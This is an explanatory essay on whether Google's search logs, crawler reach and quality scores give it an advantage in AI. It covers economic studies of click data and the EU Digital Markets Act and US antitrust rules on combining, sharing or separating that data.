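A company's incentive to break a promise about search data depends on how much the data would improve its AI. No outsider has measured that for Google, but economists have measured how much click data improves a search engine, and Cloudflare has counted the pages that different companies' crawlers reach.

An AI company that runs a search engine could use its search logs to improve the results that its chatbot uses to ground answers. Its search crawler may reach pages that block other AI companies, and sites that depend on search visitors may accept terms from it that they would refuse from anyone else. Search scores could also help its engineers pick better training text.

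### How much click data a search engine needs

If most people who search "boiler pressure low" skip the first two links and open the third, a search engine can move that link up. The thousandth click improves the ranking less than the tenth, and economists disagree about how many clicks a smaller rival needs to compete.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. Cliqz took 5,000 queries from one week in April 2020 and produced results using twelve different amounts of click data, from everything it had down to 0.1%, while changing nothing else. If ten people had clicked a link for a query, Cliqz counted five clicks with half the data, one with 10%, and none with 1%. For 493 of the queries, people then rated these results and those from Google and Bing without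 knowing which search engine had produced them.

For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and raters liked them about as much as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. Rare queries, each of which Cliqz saw about once a week, made up 74% of the traffic.

That share partly reflects Cliqz's size. A query its users typed once in a week might reach Google hundreds of times, so Google has a history for many queries that look new to a small rival. The experiment may also understate the value of data, because Cliqz didn't retrain its ranking algorithm on the smaller amounts of data. It can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with Google's data. Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was closing.

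Bing has far more data than Cliqz had, so additional data would help it less. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's internal logs to estimate how its results improve as it collects more searches. They found that each doubling of the data improves results by about the same amount. Access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate, a common measure of relevance, from 23.5% to 24.8%.

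If Google had ten times as much data as Bing, a round number chosen for illustration, that gain of 1.3 percentage points would come from about 3.3 doublings of data, at 0.4 points each. On the same curve, a newcomer with a thousandth of Bing's data would be ten doublings, or about four points, behind Bing. This is a long extrapolation, and Allcott and his colleagues already call their estimate more speculative than the rest of their work. Microsoft supplied the logs. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

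An older study, mostly by Microsoft researchers, also found modest gains. *Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, followed thousands of new queries on two large search engines. The click-through rate rose by about two percentage points over a query's first 1,000 clicks, and learning seemed to slow after that. A simple comparison of popular and rare queries showed a difference of around 20 points, but the researchers attributed most of it to popular queries being easier to answer. They also warned against dismissing a gain of two or three points. If a newcomer could reach a 60% click-through rate without any logs and the leaders were at 70%, that gain would close 20–30% of the gap. Microsoft had an interest in this warning, since it had argued to European regulators that the need for so much data keeps new search engines out.

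A search company may learn more from the same number of clicks if it can link searches to an account. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) found that Yahoo!'s results for a query improved faster when the company knew more about the people typing it. An early draft, *Data Network Effects* (2019), used about 80 million searches from July 2010. For queries where a quarter of searches initially ended on the top link, that share rose after 10,000 more searches by about 8 percentage points if the searchers had long histories with Yahoo!, and by 4.8 if they had short ones. Sapi works for the European Commission's competition department, though the draft presents the views as the researchers' own.

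The same draft cites a study by Chiou and Tucker that found no evidence that search results got worse when search engines kept users' data for less time. If that still holds, a search company could delete old logs with little harm to its results, and would have less data that might end up in model training.

Better results don't automatically win users, either. In the field experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 2,354 American desktop users installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. For some Bing users, the extension reversed the order of the results. People noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out an effect of zero. When the researchers offered Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those chose to stay with Bing afterwards. This evidence suggests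 that much of Google's lead in search comes from people never having tried anything else.

### Pages that Googlebot reaches and other crawlers don't

The best figures on crawler access come from Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers and has campaigned for Google to split its crawler in two. Palmieri and Hufnagel reported in *Google's AI advantage* (January 2026) that Googlebot reached about 8% of the pages in a two-month sample from Cloudflare's network. Search Engine Journal reported that Googlebot reached 11.6% in an earlier Cloudflare sample, from October and November 2025.

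| Crawler | Pages reached, Oct–Nov 2025 | Googlebot's lead, Oct–Nov 2025 | Googlebot's lead, January 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 3.6% | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 2.4% | 4.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 2.4% | 4.8 times | 3.0 times |
| Bingbot (Microsoft) | 2.6% | 4.5 times | 3.3 times |
| PerplexityBot | 0.06% | nearly 200 times | 167 times |

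Googlebot's lead over the OpenAI and Anthropic crawlers shrank sharply between the two samples. The January figures imply that GPTBot reached about 4.5% of pages and ClaudeBot about 4.7%, roughly twice its earlier share. The companies may have crawled more, or Cloudflare may have sampled differently. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was still saying on 30 January that Google saw 3.2 times as much of the web as OpenAI. That matches the older sample, but Cloudflare's newer figure was 1.76.

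Cloudflare also helps cause the gap it measures. Its customers have blocked AI crawlers automatically since July 2025, and the company had counted 416 billion blocked requests when Prince discussed them at a conference, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare*. A web host with no blocking product might record a smaller gap.

Sites blocking crawlers can't explain the whole gap, because few sites block Bingbot, yet it reached fewer pages than GPTBot. Google crawls more than Microsoft, and it has a reason to crawl heavily, since a search engine has to find pages and keep checking them for changes, while a company that only wants training text can copy a page once. The comparison also leaves out OpenAI's two other crawlers.

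Extra pages help pretraining less than their number would lead one to expect, because developers discard most crawled text. Developers that respect sites' refusals to be crawled lose more when good sites refuse. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, found that by 2024 robots.txt files restricted about 5% of all text in C4, an open training dataset, but at least 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources.

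Google loses some pages too, because sites can use Google-Extended to withhold them from Gemini. In general-purpose models, its advantage comes mostly from sites that block its competitors but forget about Google-Extended or decide not to use it. The advantage has been larger in the AI features of Search, where Google has long been able to use pages that sites withheld from Gemini. Google also has years of stored pages, and the CMA cited its large existing index as one reason why letting publishers withdraw their pages shouldn't do much harm to Google's models.

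### Sites that can't afford to leave search

Publishers block Google's search crawler much less often than other AI companies' crawlers. Cooper and Arnao (2026), in *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services*, reviewed studies in which the percentage of sites disallowing Googlebot was in the very low single digits, and in some samples under 1%. Palmieri and Hufnagel report that, among customers of Cloudflare's blocking tool, nearly seven times as many sites blocked crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot. These customers chose a product for controlling AI crawlers, so they probably block more than most sites do.

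Suppose an AI company's use of a newspaper's articles costs the newspaper £200,000 a year in lost readers. The newspaper will block that company's crawler unless the company pays about that much. If Google's AI does the same harm, the newspaper can stop all of it only by blocking Googlebot, which would cost it £3 million a year in lost search visitors. So it will accept the £200,000 loss without asking for payment. Google would get the articles for free while its competitor had to pay for them, even if Google's AI were worse.

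Google's bargaining power with publishers rests partly on the readers it sends them. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that in July 2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor Anthropic sent back, down from 286,000 in January, while Perplexity's fetched 194. A publisher loses almost no readers by blocking any crawler with a ratio as high as Anthropic's. Google can fairly say that it earned its access by sending readers, though that argument weakens as more people get their answers from an AI Overview without visiting the site.

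The newspaper's position has improved since Google began letting sites opt out of its AI features while staying in Search, which the UK regulator now requires for British users. If the newspaper trusts the opt-out, it can use it without losing £3 million, but it still has little bargaining power if other newspapers stay in. Cooper and Arnao also point to libraries, archives and research repositories. Many of these have no bargaining power over Google and no commercial reason to compete with it, so licensing fees would do little for them.

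### Whether search scores make better training data

Nobody has published a comparison between models trained on text chosen with search scores and models trained on text chosen some other way. The American trial showed that DeepMind was interested in Google's search signals, but not how much those signals helped.

The choice of filter matters. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) reported that a seven-billion-parameter language model trained on their heavily filtered DCLM dataset scored 64% on a broad test of knowledge. The model scored 6.6 percentage points higher than the best earlier model built from open data and took 40% less computing to train.

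They did this without a search engine. The examples of good text that taught their filter included popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so readers' votes helped identify good text, much as clicks do for Google. A company with search scores would have such ratings for far more of the web, including obscure sites that nobody discusses on Reddit. But the text itself provides some of that information, since a small model can often tell a repair guide from copied advertising. Search scores would probably add most when an unreliable site publishes text that looks respectable, such as a fluent but invented medical page. How much that would improve a finished model is a guess.

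### One privacy policy for two services

A company could also use its search data to win customers for an AI product without training on it. Economists call it "platform envelopment" when a company with a strong position in one market uses its existing users or data to enter another. In *Harnessing Platform Envelopment in the Digital World*, Condorelli and Padilla (2020) analysed a version they called privacy policy tying, in which a company asks people to let it combine their data from both markets. In the strict form, people can't use either service unless they accept.

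Suppose a search company's assistant costs $12 a year per user to run, and a start-up's assistant does the same job for $10. The start-up can charge $11, make a profit and win the market. Now suppose the search company requires its users to accept a single privacy policy, and combining their chats with their searches earns it an extra $5 a year per user from advertising. It can sell its assistant for $7 without losing money. The start-up would lose money below $10, so the less efficient company wins.

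Users are better off at first because they pay $7 instead of $11. They lose later if the start-up closes and the search company raises its price or stops improving the assistant.

A company can use the same tactic to protect its original market, as Condorelli and Padilla (2024) argue in *Data-Driven Envelopment with Privacy-Policy Tying*. Say the search company makes $100 million a year, and would make $60 million if the start-up also launched a search engine. The start-up can do that profitably only if it alone has the chat data. The search company sells its own assistant below cost, losing $25 million a year, and takes the users and their chats. The start-up then never launches its search engine, and the search company makes $75 million instead of $60 million. Padilla, who works for the consultancy Compass Lexecon, said in the firm's *Platform Envelopment Through Privacy Policy Tying* (2020)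 that a ban on combining the data might be the best remedy.

Langus and Lipatov (2021), who are also economic consultants, thought this model was too narrow to justify new rules in *Does Envelopment through Data Advantage Call for New Regulation?*. Their main objection is that the model assumes one company gets all the data, whereas people often use two competing services and leave data with both. The model also lets the established company move first. They cite a study of 42 envelopment cases, in which the newcomer drove out the existing company in only four, failed in eight, and went on competing with it in the other 30.

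The objections fit AI quite well. Many people use both ChatGPT and Gemini, and OpenAI had a popular chatbot before Google did, then added search to it. If Google hoped to keep a chatbot company out of search by holding the data, it failed. The $7 assistant example is harder to dismiss because it only requires the combined data to be worth something to the company that holds both parts, even if that company didn't move first and its data isn't exclusive. A start-up with no search or advertising business has no second set of data to combine with its own.

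### Privacy law and market concentration

Privacy law could strengthen large companies if they find it easier to comply with than smaller ones do. Hoofnagle and his colleagues expected the GDPR to push companies towards using data in-house, and economists have since studied whether it helped the biggest firms.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google's and Facebook's share grew. By the end of 2018 the effect had disappeared overall but persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had scrutinised most.

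Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*. After the GDPR took effect, websites cut back on web technology suppliers, including websites that the law didn't cover. All the suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less, and its share of the advertising and analytics markets grew.

Both studies support the idea that a privacy law can favour a big company, at least for a while. They don't test whether moving data inside a company is easier than moving it between companies. The websites were choosing among outside suppliers, and nervous owners may simply have chosen a name they trusted. No comparable study covers search logs.

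Since the Digi judgment, purpose limitation has clearly covered a company's internal copies of data as well as transfers to other companies. The advantage that search logs give a company with both a search engine and an AI business therefore comes largely from weaker enforcement inside companies. If regulators enforced the rule as strictly there as they do between companies, they would both protect users and narrow the advantage. The usual conflict between privacy and competition arises when a regulator wants the company to share its logs with rivals.

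### Leading models from companies without a search engine

Running a search engine hasn't given Google the best general model. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI first and second, ahead of Google's. Anthropic has never run a general search engine, and OpenAI was a leading developer before it offered search.

A company can therefore build a leading model without owning a search engine. Google pretrained Gemini on pages from its search crawler and still came behind, which is fairly good evidence that Googlebot's reach isn't decisive in pretraining. But the companies also differ in staff, chips and training methods, so Gemini might have ranked even lower without Googlebot's pages.

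The ranking is much weaker evidence about the value of search logs, because the American court found that Google doesn't train Gemini on them, so all three companies were competing without them. Google's own decision that pretraining on search data wasn't worthwhile is better evidence. Google has more to lose than most companies, both in users' trust and with several regulators, and those risks may have influenced the decision more than any doubt about the data. A company with little reputation to protect could decide differently. Still, it's hard to believe that Google would have passed up the logs while trailing two competitors if it had expected a very large improvement from them.

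Pretraining can't tell a model that a museum closed this morning, so an assistant needs a fresh search index and a good way to rank its contents to provide current information. OpenAI evidently thought Google's search would help, because it asked for a grounding partnership, which Google refused. Reuters reported from the American trial in April 2025 that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said OpenAI was years away from answering 80% of queries with its own search technology. Turley had a reason to stress the difficulty, because OpenAI wanted the court to open up Google's data.

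Cliqz fell furthest behind Google on rare questions, and a chatbot gets many of them because people type whole sentences about their own situations. Learning from the market leader also helps a smaller search engine. In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen took the leader's data away from a smaller Chinese search engine for some of its users, and the click-through rate on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

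An assistant may need click data less than a search engine does, though. It can rewrite a clumsy question, run several searches, open ten pages and ignore the poor ones, which few people bother to do. It can also recognise that two differently worded questions mean the same thing. In 2017, He and colleagues used click records to do this, and found that 1.1 billion rare queries amounted to about a tenth as many distinct requests. A language model can do some of this from its general training, without click records. Google apparently considers FastSearch's weaker results good enough for the Gemini app.

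All these economic studies measure which links people click in a list, or how they rate the list. A better test for AI would give one model the same questions with each of several search engines and check its answers. The questions would need to include recent events and obscure local facts, because popular questions alone would probably show no difference.

Chatbot companies also collect their own logs, including which sources people open after reading an answer. If the logarithmic curve holds for these logs, the early data will help most, and OpenAI could catch up quickly on common questions. Rare questions would take much longer, such as which page has the right opening hours for a village museum that three people ask about in a year.

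## Competition rules: separating the data or sharing it

If search data gives a company an unfair lead in AI, a regulator can stop the company from using the data outside search, or make it share some of the data with competitors. The European Union does both under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which has bound the largest platforms since March 2024. The DMA applies to services that the European Commission has designated. Google's include Search, YouTube, Maps, Chrome and Android, but not the Gemini app, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

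### Consent before combining data

Article 5(2) of the DMA forbids a gatekeeper (a company with a designated service) to combine personal data from that service with personal data from its other services, unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented. The gatekeeper also needs consent to use personal data from the designated service in another service that it provides separately, or the other way round. Google would therefore need a European user's consent to use her searches in the Gemini app, or her Gemini chats in Search, even though the app isn't a designated service.

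Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act is stricter than the GDPR. Most AI developers justify training by their legitimate interests, which doesn't require consent. A gatekeeper can't use that justification for data covered by Article 5(2), and it can't claim that it needs the data to fulfil its contract with the user. If a user refuses consent, the company can't ask again for a year. It must also offer that user an equivalent service, though it may be less personalised.

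In early 2024, Google began asking Europeans which of seven services they wanted to link: Search, YouTube, Chrome, Maps, Play, Shopping and its advertising services. Gemini wasn't on the list. Italy's competition authority investigated whether the request misled people, and closed the case after Google promised to explain it better. Even a clear request wouldn't settle much about AI, because someone who links Search and YouTube to get better video suggestions hasn't agreed to let Google train a chatbot on their searches.

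The rule protects the people who use Google's services. It does not protect a newspaper or a man named in a court report, because neither is the user whose data Google is combining.

A gatekeeper could also avoid Article 5(2) by building the assistant into the search engine. The article covers services that the company provides separately, and Google maintains that Search is one integrated product. If that is right, Google can use searches to train the model behind AI Overviews without breaching the DMA, and the same applies to AI Mode, which looks much like a chatbot. Nobody has tested this argument in court. The article also covers only personal data, so it probably doesn't apply to a site's quality score.

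In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under Article 5(2) because people on Facebook and Instagram had to accept the combination of their data for advertising or pay for a subscription. The Commission could see this violation because the choice was shown to anyone with an account. Users can't see a training job read the wrong table, so the Commission would need the company's lineage records to find it.

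### The German commitments and the joint guidelines

Germany's competition authority extended the consent rule to more services in October 2023, when it accepted commitments from Google under a German law on companies that are powerful across several markets. Google agreed to ask users before combining their data across more than 25 services outside the DMA's list, including Gmail, Google News, Contacts and Google Assistant.

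The extension fills a gap because Gmail isn't a designated service either, so only the GDPR, and not the DMA, restricts Google from moving data between Gmail and the Gemini app. In Germany, the commitments also require Google to ask users for permission for the services they name. But the authority accepted that list when Google's chatbot was still called Bard and had been available in Germany for less than three months. Google launches AI features every few weeks, so a list of products soon goes out of date.

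A company that asks for consent under the DMA must also meet the GDPR's standard for it, and different officials enforce each law. In October 2025 the Commission and the EDPB published draft joint guidelines on how the laws fit together, including how a gatekeeper should ask before combining data. The European Commission (2026) reported broad support from commenters and expected to adopt the final text in the last quarter of 2026. According to the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting*, both bodies must adopt it. For now, companies have only the draft, but its paragraphs on anonymising search data have already shaped the EU's other strategy, data sharing.

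### The search data that Google first offered

Article 6(11) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to give rival search engines access to "ranking, query, click and view data" on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The gatekeeper must anonymise any personal data it shares. Google opened a licensing programme the day before the duty took effect. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European file held about 30 billion rows each quarter and that the data was on average four and a half months old when a buyer received it. Google gave no location more specific than the country.

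Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. This helps protect privacy, but people phrase their searches in many different ways, and the filter removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission. The remaining queries were mostly popular ones, and the experiment at Cliqz suggests that small search engines need the least help with those. Google also excluded chatbots from the programme. The Commission found no meaningful uptake, and after two years of talks it decided to write the terms itself.

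### Who can have the data under the 2026 order

The Commission adopted its decision on 16 July 2026. Applicants must run a search engine with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and a chatbot that searches the web counts as a search engine. They must also have provided the service in the EU for two years or, if the company is younger than that, have raised more than €50 million. Google can turn away companies under EU sanctions and those controlled by a country that poses a serious security risk.

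Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a generally favourable legal commentary, objected to having Google assess security risks. When a foreign company wants to buy a European one, public authorities make that assessment with help from intelligence services, which Google doesn't have. The commentary also warned that the €50 million test could shut out a technically excellent newcomer with little capital. Both points seem right. The Commission presumably wanted the test to exclude shell companies that exist only to collect the data, and it does, but an audit before access would catch many of them anyway.

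Recipients get daily records with much more detail than before. As a general rule, the Commission wants Google to share the data it uses to improve its own search engine, as far as anonymisation allows. Google must wait at least seven days after a search before sharing data about it. The order doesn't cover Google's algorithms.

### What a rival would see

Suppose the woman who searched for "epilepsy tablets recall pregnant" lives in Cork. Before sharing search data, Google removes everything that identifies her directly and drops queries that are unusually long or contain rare words. Her query is four common words, so Google probably shares it.

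Next, Google replaces her location with a region, which for her would be Cork and Kerry together, home to about 740,000 people. If fewer than 1,000 users share the same region, device type and language, Google must make these details even less specific or drop the record. The Commission says that 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. The rival learns that somebody in south-west Ireland searched for those words in English on a phone and opened a particular news report.

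The figure of 1,000 doesn't count people who typed the same query, so she could be the only person in Ireland who ever typed hers. Google's old filter would have removed her query, since 30 people are unlikely to have typed those exact words.

The main dispute about the order is how much this matters. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026) argues that a query can be unique without identifying anyone. That is plainly true of her query, which contains nothing that reveals who she is. It is less true of a query that uses ordinary words to describe a rare job in a small town, and the earlier Wolters Kluwer commentary noted that the filters would let a combination like that through.

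Several linked queries reveal more than one query. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs without names, and journalists identified some of the people by reading through their searches. The order lets Google link at most three consecutive related queries. If the woman had searched for the recall, then added "pregnant", then asked about a different tablet, a rival might see all three queries, but not what she looked for the next day.

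A contract covers the remaining risk. Recipients may not try to identify anyone, pass the data on or keep it beyond a fixed period. They must work on it in an isolated system where it can't be joined to their other data, which blocks the usual method of re-identification. The Commission says it can order extra audits at any time if it has concerns. Companies that run chatbots also face an evaluation before release to check that the model doesn't reproduce the search data.

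Companies that receive Google's search data may use it to correct spelling, rank results, decide which sites to index, and retrieve pages for a chatbot to base its answers on. They may not use it to advertise, profile consumers, copy Google's results wholesale, or train general-purpose models. The ban on training will be hard to audit for search signals, because a ranking system trained on Google's clicks could later help choose pretraining text.

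### What it costs and how it could fail

The Commission based the price on what it costs Google to share the data, plus a limited return on the capital needed. Google had wanted a price based on the data's value. For example, if preparing the dataset costs Google €12 million and six companies have qualified or begun an audit within the first six months, each company's share is €2 million, and any company that joins later pays the same. If only three of the six buy, Google recovers €6 million, at least from this part of the price. Each buyer can have the data for up to five years, a limit the Commission hopes will push buyers to develop their own technology.

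The low price helps small search engines, but it gives Google no commercial reason to make the programme work. A company that licenses a patent earns more when more people sign. Under this programme, as Wolters Kluwer points out, each new customer pays very little and may take some of Google's users, so Google benefits if the data arrives late or isn't very useful. Customers get no temporary access while the parties argue about price, and no independent auditor checks Google's costs. The Commission can reject Google's figures and make it submit new ones, but this takes time.

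Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supported the plan because it should help rivals overcome the advantages of scale, and presented it as a model for other countries. *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures for Google Search Data* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, opposed including chatbots. It also argued that the measures went much further than the American ones, and that protecting users' privacy properly would be prohibitively expensive for Google. Hirst's *EU order for Google search data draws concerns technical and political* (2026) reported that some critics compared the order to expropriation and that the Trump administration lobbied against it.

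Critics call the order "expropriation", which seems too strong a word because Google keeps all its data and recovers its costs. But they have a point that Google paid to build the service that attracted searches on this scale, and that letting rivals share the resulting data could weaken the incentive to build the next such service. The Commission replies that rivals get only a degraded subset of the data and that Google keeps its algorithms.

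### The privacy objections

In May 2026, while the measures were still a draft, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), sent the Commission a letter with an annex that welcomed several of the technical steps but declined to endorse the plan as a whole. The board wanted technical changes to the data to remove most of the risk, with contracts covering only what remained. It had at first understood that recipients could train any of their AI models on the data. It also warned that including chatbots could change how recipients reuse the data and how easily someone could identify the people behind it.

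The final version is stricter than the April draft. The Commission raised the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000. It dropped the query's timestamp, the device identifier, and detailed measurements of what was on the user's screen, all of which can help identify a user. It also added the isolated system and the limit of three linked queries.

On 29 September 2026 Google appealed the data-sharing order to the EU's General Court and asked the court to suspend it in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Unless the court suspends the order, Google must start sharing search data in January 2027. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported Google's complaint that the order lacks adequate safeguards and that users' data would be shared without their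 knowledge and consent. Nick Fox, a senior vice-president at Google, said that people bring to Search "questions that you don't ask your spouse", and that hackers could get at them once they left Google's data centres (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

Sharing the data does increase the risk of hacking, because every extra copy is another target and a contract can't prevent theft. But someone who stole a rival's copy would get queries without the names and times that Google's own logs contain. Google also has an obvious interest in the outcome. Its old filter protected privacy very well but left competitors with almost nothing they needed.

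### The American judgment

In the United States, Google has to share data because it broke antitrust law. Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia set out the remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment that December. The remedies cover chatbots because the court wanted to stop Google's dominance in search from carrying over into AI. The government's proposed definition of an AI product would have included features in Photos and Gmail, but the court narrowed it to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics.

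The terms of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) differ from the European ones in ways that matter for model training:

| | European order | American judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Search engines and chatbots with search, checked by an auditor | "Qualified Competitors", including AI companies, certified every year |
| Data about people's searches | Daily records | The data behind two Google ranking systems, GLUE and RankEmbed, released at least twice |
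| Data about web pages | Only pages that appeared in results | Every page in the index: address, when Google first saw it and last crawled it, spam score |
| Anonymisation | Steps fixed in the order | Safeguards chosen by the government with a technical committee |
| Use in AI | Improving search only; no training of general-purpose models | Serving users through a search engine, search ads or an AI product |
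| Price | Cost plus a limited return | Marginal cost |

The American licence leaves more room for training. A chatbot company could argue that training its model on Google's click data is a way of serving users through its AI product, and the judgment doesn't explicitly rule that out. The government and the technical committee were to draft a template for the licence, which could exclude this use. A rival that receives the spam scores, which are search signals, could also use them to filter training text, much as DeepMind considered doing. The judgment protects Google's other ranking signals as trade secrets.

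Google must also sell its search results to these competitors for five years, for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year and a falling share after that. This helps ordinary search engines more than chatbots, because the duty covers only queries from human users, not synthetic ones. When a chatbot turns one question into six searches, it isn't clear how many of the six count as human queries. Google may not use the competitors' queries for its own products beyond what the narrowest terms in its existing contracts allow. This restriction, ordered by an antitrust court, is a form of purpose limitation inside Google. If anyone can check that Google complies, it protects DuckDuckGo users' queries from ending up in Google's training data.

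The technical committee is a panel of experts that helps the government enforce the judgment. Mehta called it an "instrument" of the Justice Department, according to Courthouse News, and said he would still hear significant objections from Google. The committee is involved in the privacy safeguards and can authorise a recipient to pass data on, but its role does not include inspecting what Google's search division gives to DeepMind. The judgment offers publishers nothing, since Mehta had already declined to order an opt-out from AI training.

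Little of this had happened by the autumn of 2026. In May, Mehta refused to suspend the sharing duties because nobody could measure the harm until the details were settled, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. Google could ask again once a competitor was lined up for access (Perlman, 2026, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*). Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported Google's later complaint that the government's proposed terms went beyond what the court had intended.

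Both sides have also appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to stop Google from paying Apple and others a share of its search advertising revenue. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If Google wins, its US duty to share data ends, because that duty rests on the monopoly finding. The European duty would remain even if Google won a challenge to its details, because it applies for as long as Search is a designated service, whether or not Google has done anything wrong.

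### Sharing as a new use of people's searches

Suppose the woman in Cork refuses to link Search with any other Google service. Google then can't use her searches in the Gemini app. But her anonymised query about epilepsy tablets could still go to OpenAI to improve the search engine behind ChatGPT, and nobody has to ask her. She typed it to find out about a recall, so OpenAI would be using it for a new purpose in any ordinary sense of the word.

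The EU justifies making a search engine share data with its rivals partly through the GDPR, which lets a company reuse personal data for a new purpose if EU law provides for it and that law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act is such a law, although a court could still find that the order to share data goes further than is proportionate. The EU also relies on anonymisation, because a rival isn't processing personal data if nobody can realistically link a query to the person who typed it.

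The DMA's rules anonymise only the person who searched, so people named in other people's searches may still be identifiable. If a neighbour searches for a local councillor's name together with "affair", the order protects the neighbour, but the councillor's name may be common enough to pass the filter for rare words. The EDPB's comments stress that the GDPR still applies in full to people like the councillor, so a rival needs its own legal basis for holding the record. Wolters Kluwer's commentary goes further and argues that the DMA shouldn't have a weaker standard of anonymisation than the GDPR. The EDPB seems to have had a similar concern, because it cautioned that the measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other situations. A company that wanted to sell its search logs therefore couldn't assume that following the order's measures would anonymise them.

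Google is right that users haven't consented. Asking for their consent probably wouldn't work, though, because Google would design the question and gain from every refusal. Google could better address people's discomfort by telling them clearly on its settings page that the sharing happens.

Google's argument also applies to its own AI training. Google left queries typed by fewer than 30 people out of its dataset because it considered them too revealing to share, even without a name attached. If such a query is still personal data in a rival's isolated system, it must also be personal data inside Google, which has the original logs. On that reasoning, disconnecting searches from accounts before training isn't enough to put them outside the GDPR or Article 5(2). Google can reply that its data centres are safer, but that concerns security, not whether the data is personal.

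The United States has no general federal rule of purpose limitation, so the question arises differently there. The court reasoned that Google gained data through illegal conduct and shouldn't keep the whole benefit. The people who typed the searches weren't parties to the case, and their protection depends on safeguards that the government chooses later. Google (2025) argued in its brief on the judgment that letting competitors sell or share the data would violate users' privacy, and the judgment bans them from doing so unless the committee or the court authorises it. That exception is wider than any in the European order, which prohibits disclosure to any third party.

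### Splitting the company

Both strategies leave Google with the logs and the models. A regulator could instead impose structural separation, making Google sell one of the businesses so that Search and DeepMind had different owners. This remedy has a long history outside technology. In 1906 the US Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that also sold coal could favour its own coal over its customers'.

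The case for a split rests on incentives. Today, an engineer at Google who copies click data into a training set helps the company. After a split, the search company would be giving away something valuable, so it would want payment and a contract, which a regulator could read. Nobody would need to trace millions of datasets to learn whether the logs had moved between the two companies. The search company would also have good reason to sell grounding to all AI developers, including OpenAI, whose request Google turned down.

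The most serious objection to the split is that it would divide the company in the wrong place. The search division already trains its own generative model on queries and on pages that publishers withheld from Gemini. A separate search company would still want AI answers, so it would build or license a model and continue training it on its logs. One company would still both rank results and write answers, with the same difficulties of labelling and checking. The split would not stop data sharing either, since the two companies could agree to a sale that was profitable for both, and the GDPR would then be the main limit on it.

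Breaking up Google would also weaken competition in AI. Its AI laboratory is one of a handful that can compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the search business helps fund it. Google's models currently rank behind both companies' models, which makes it hard to argue that search data has let Google take over the market. A court would want better evidence of this before breaking up the company.

American courts have been reluctant to break up technology companies, even where they found a violation. In the search case, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. The government had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, but it dropped that demand before the remedies hearing. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports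 that by September 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC had failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies. Under the DMA, the European Commission can break up a company only after it has repeatedly broken the rules.

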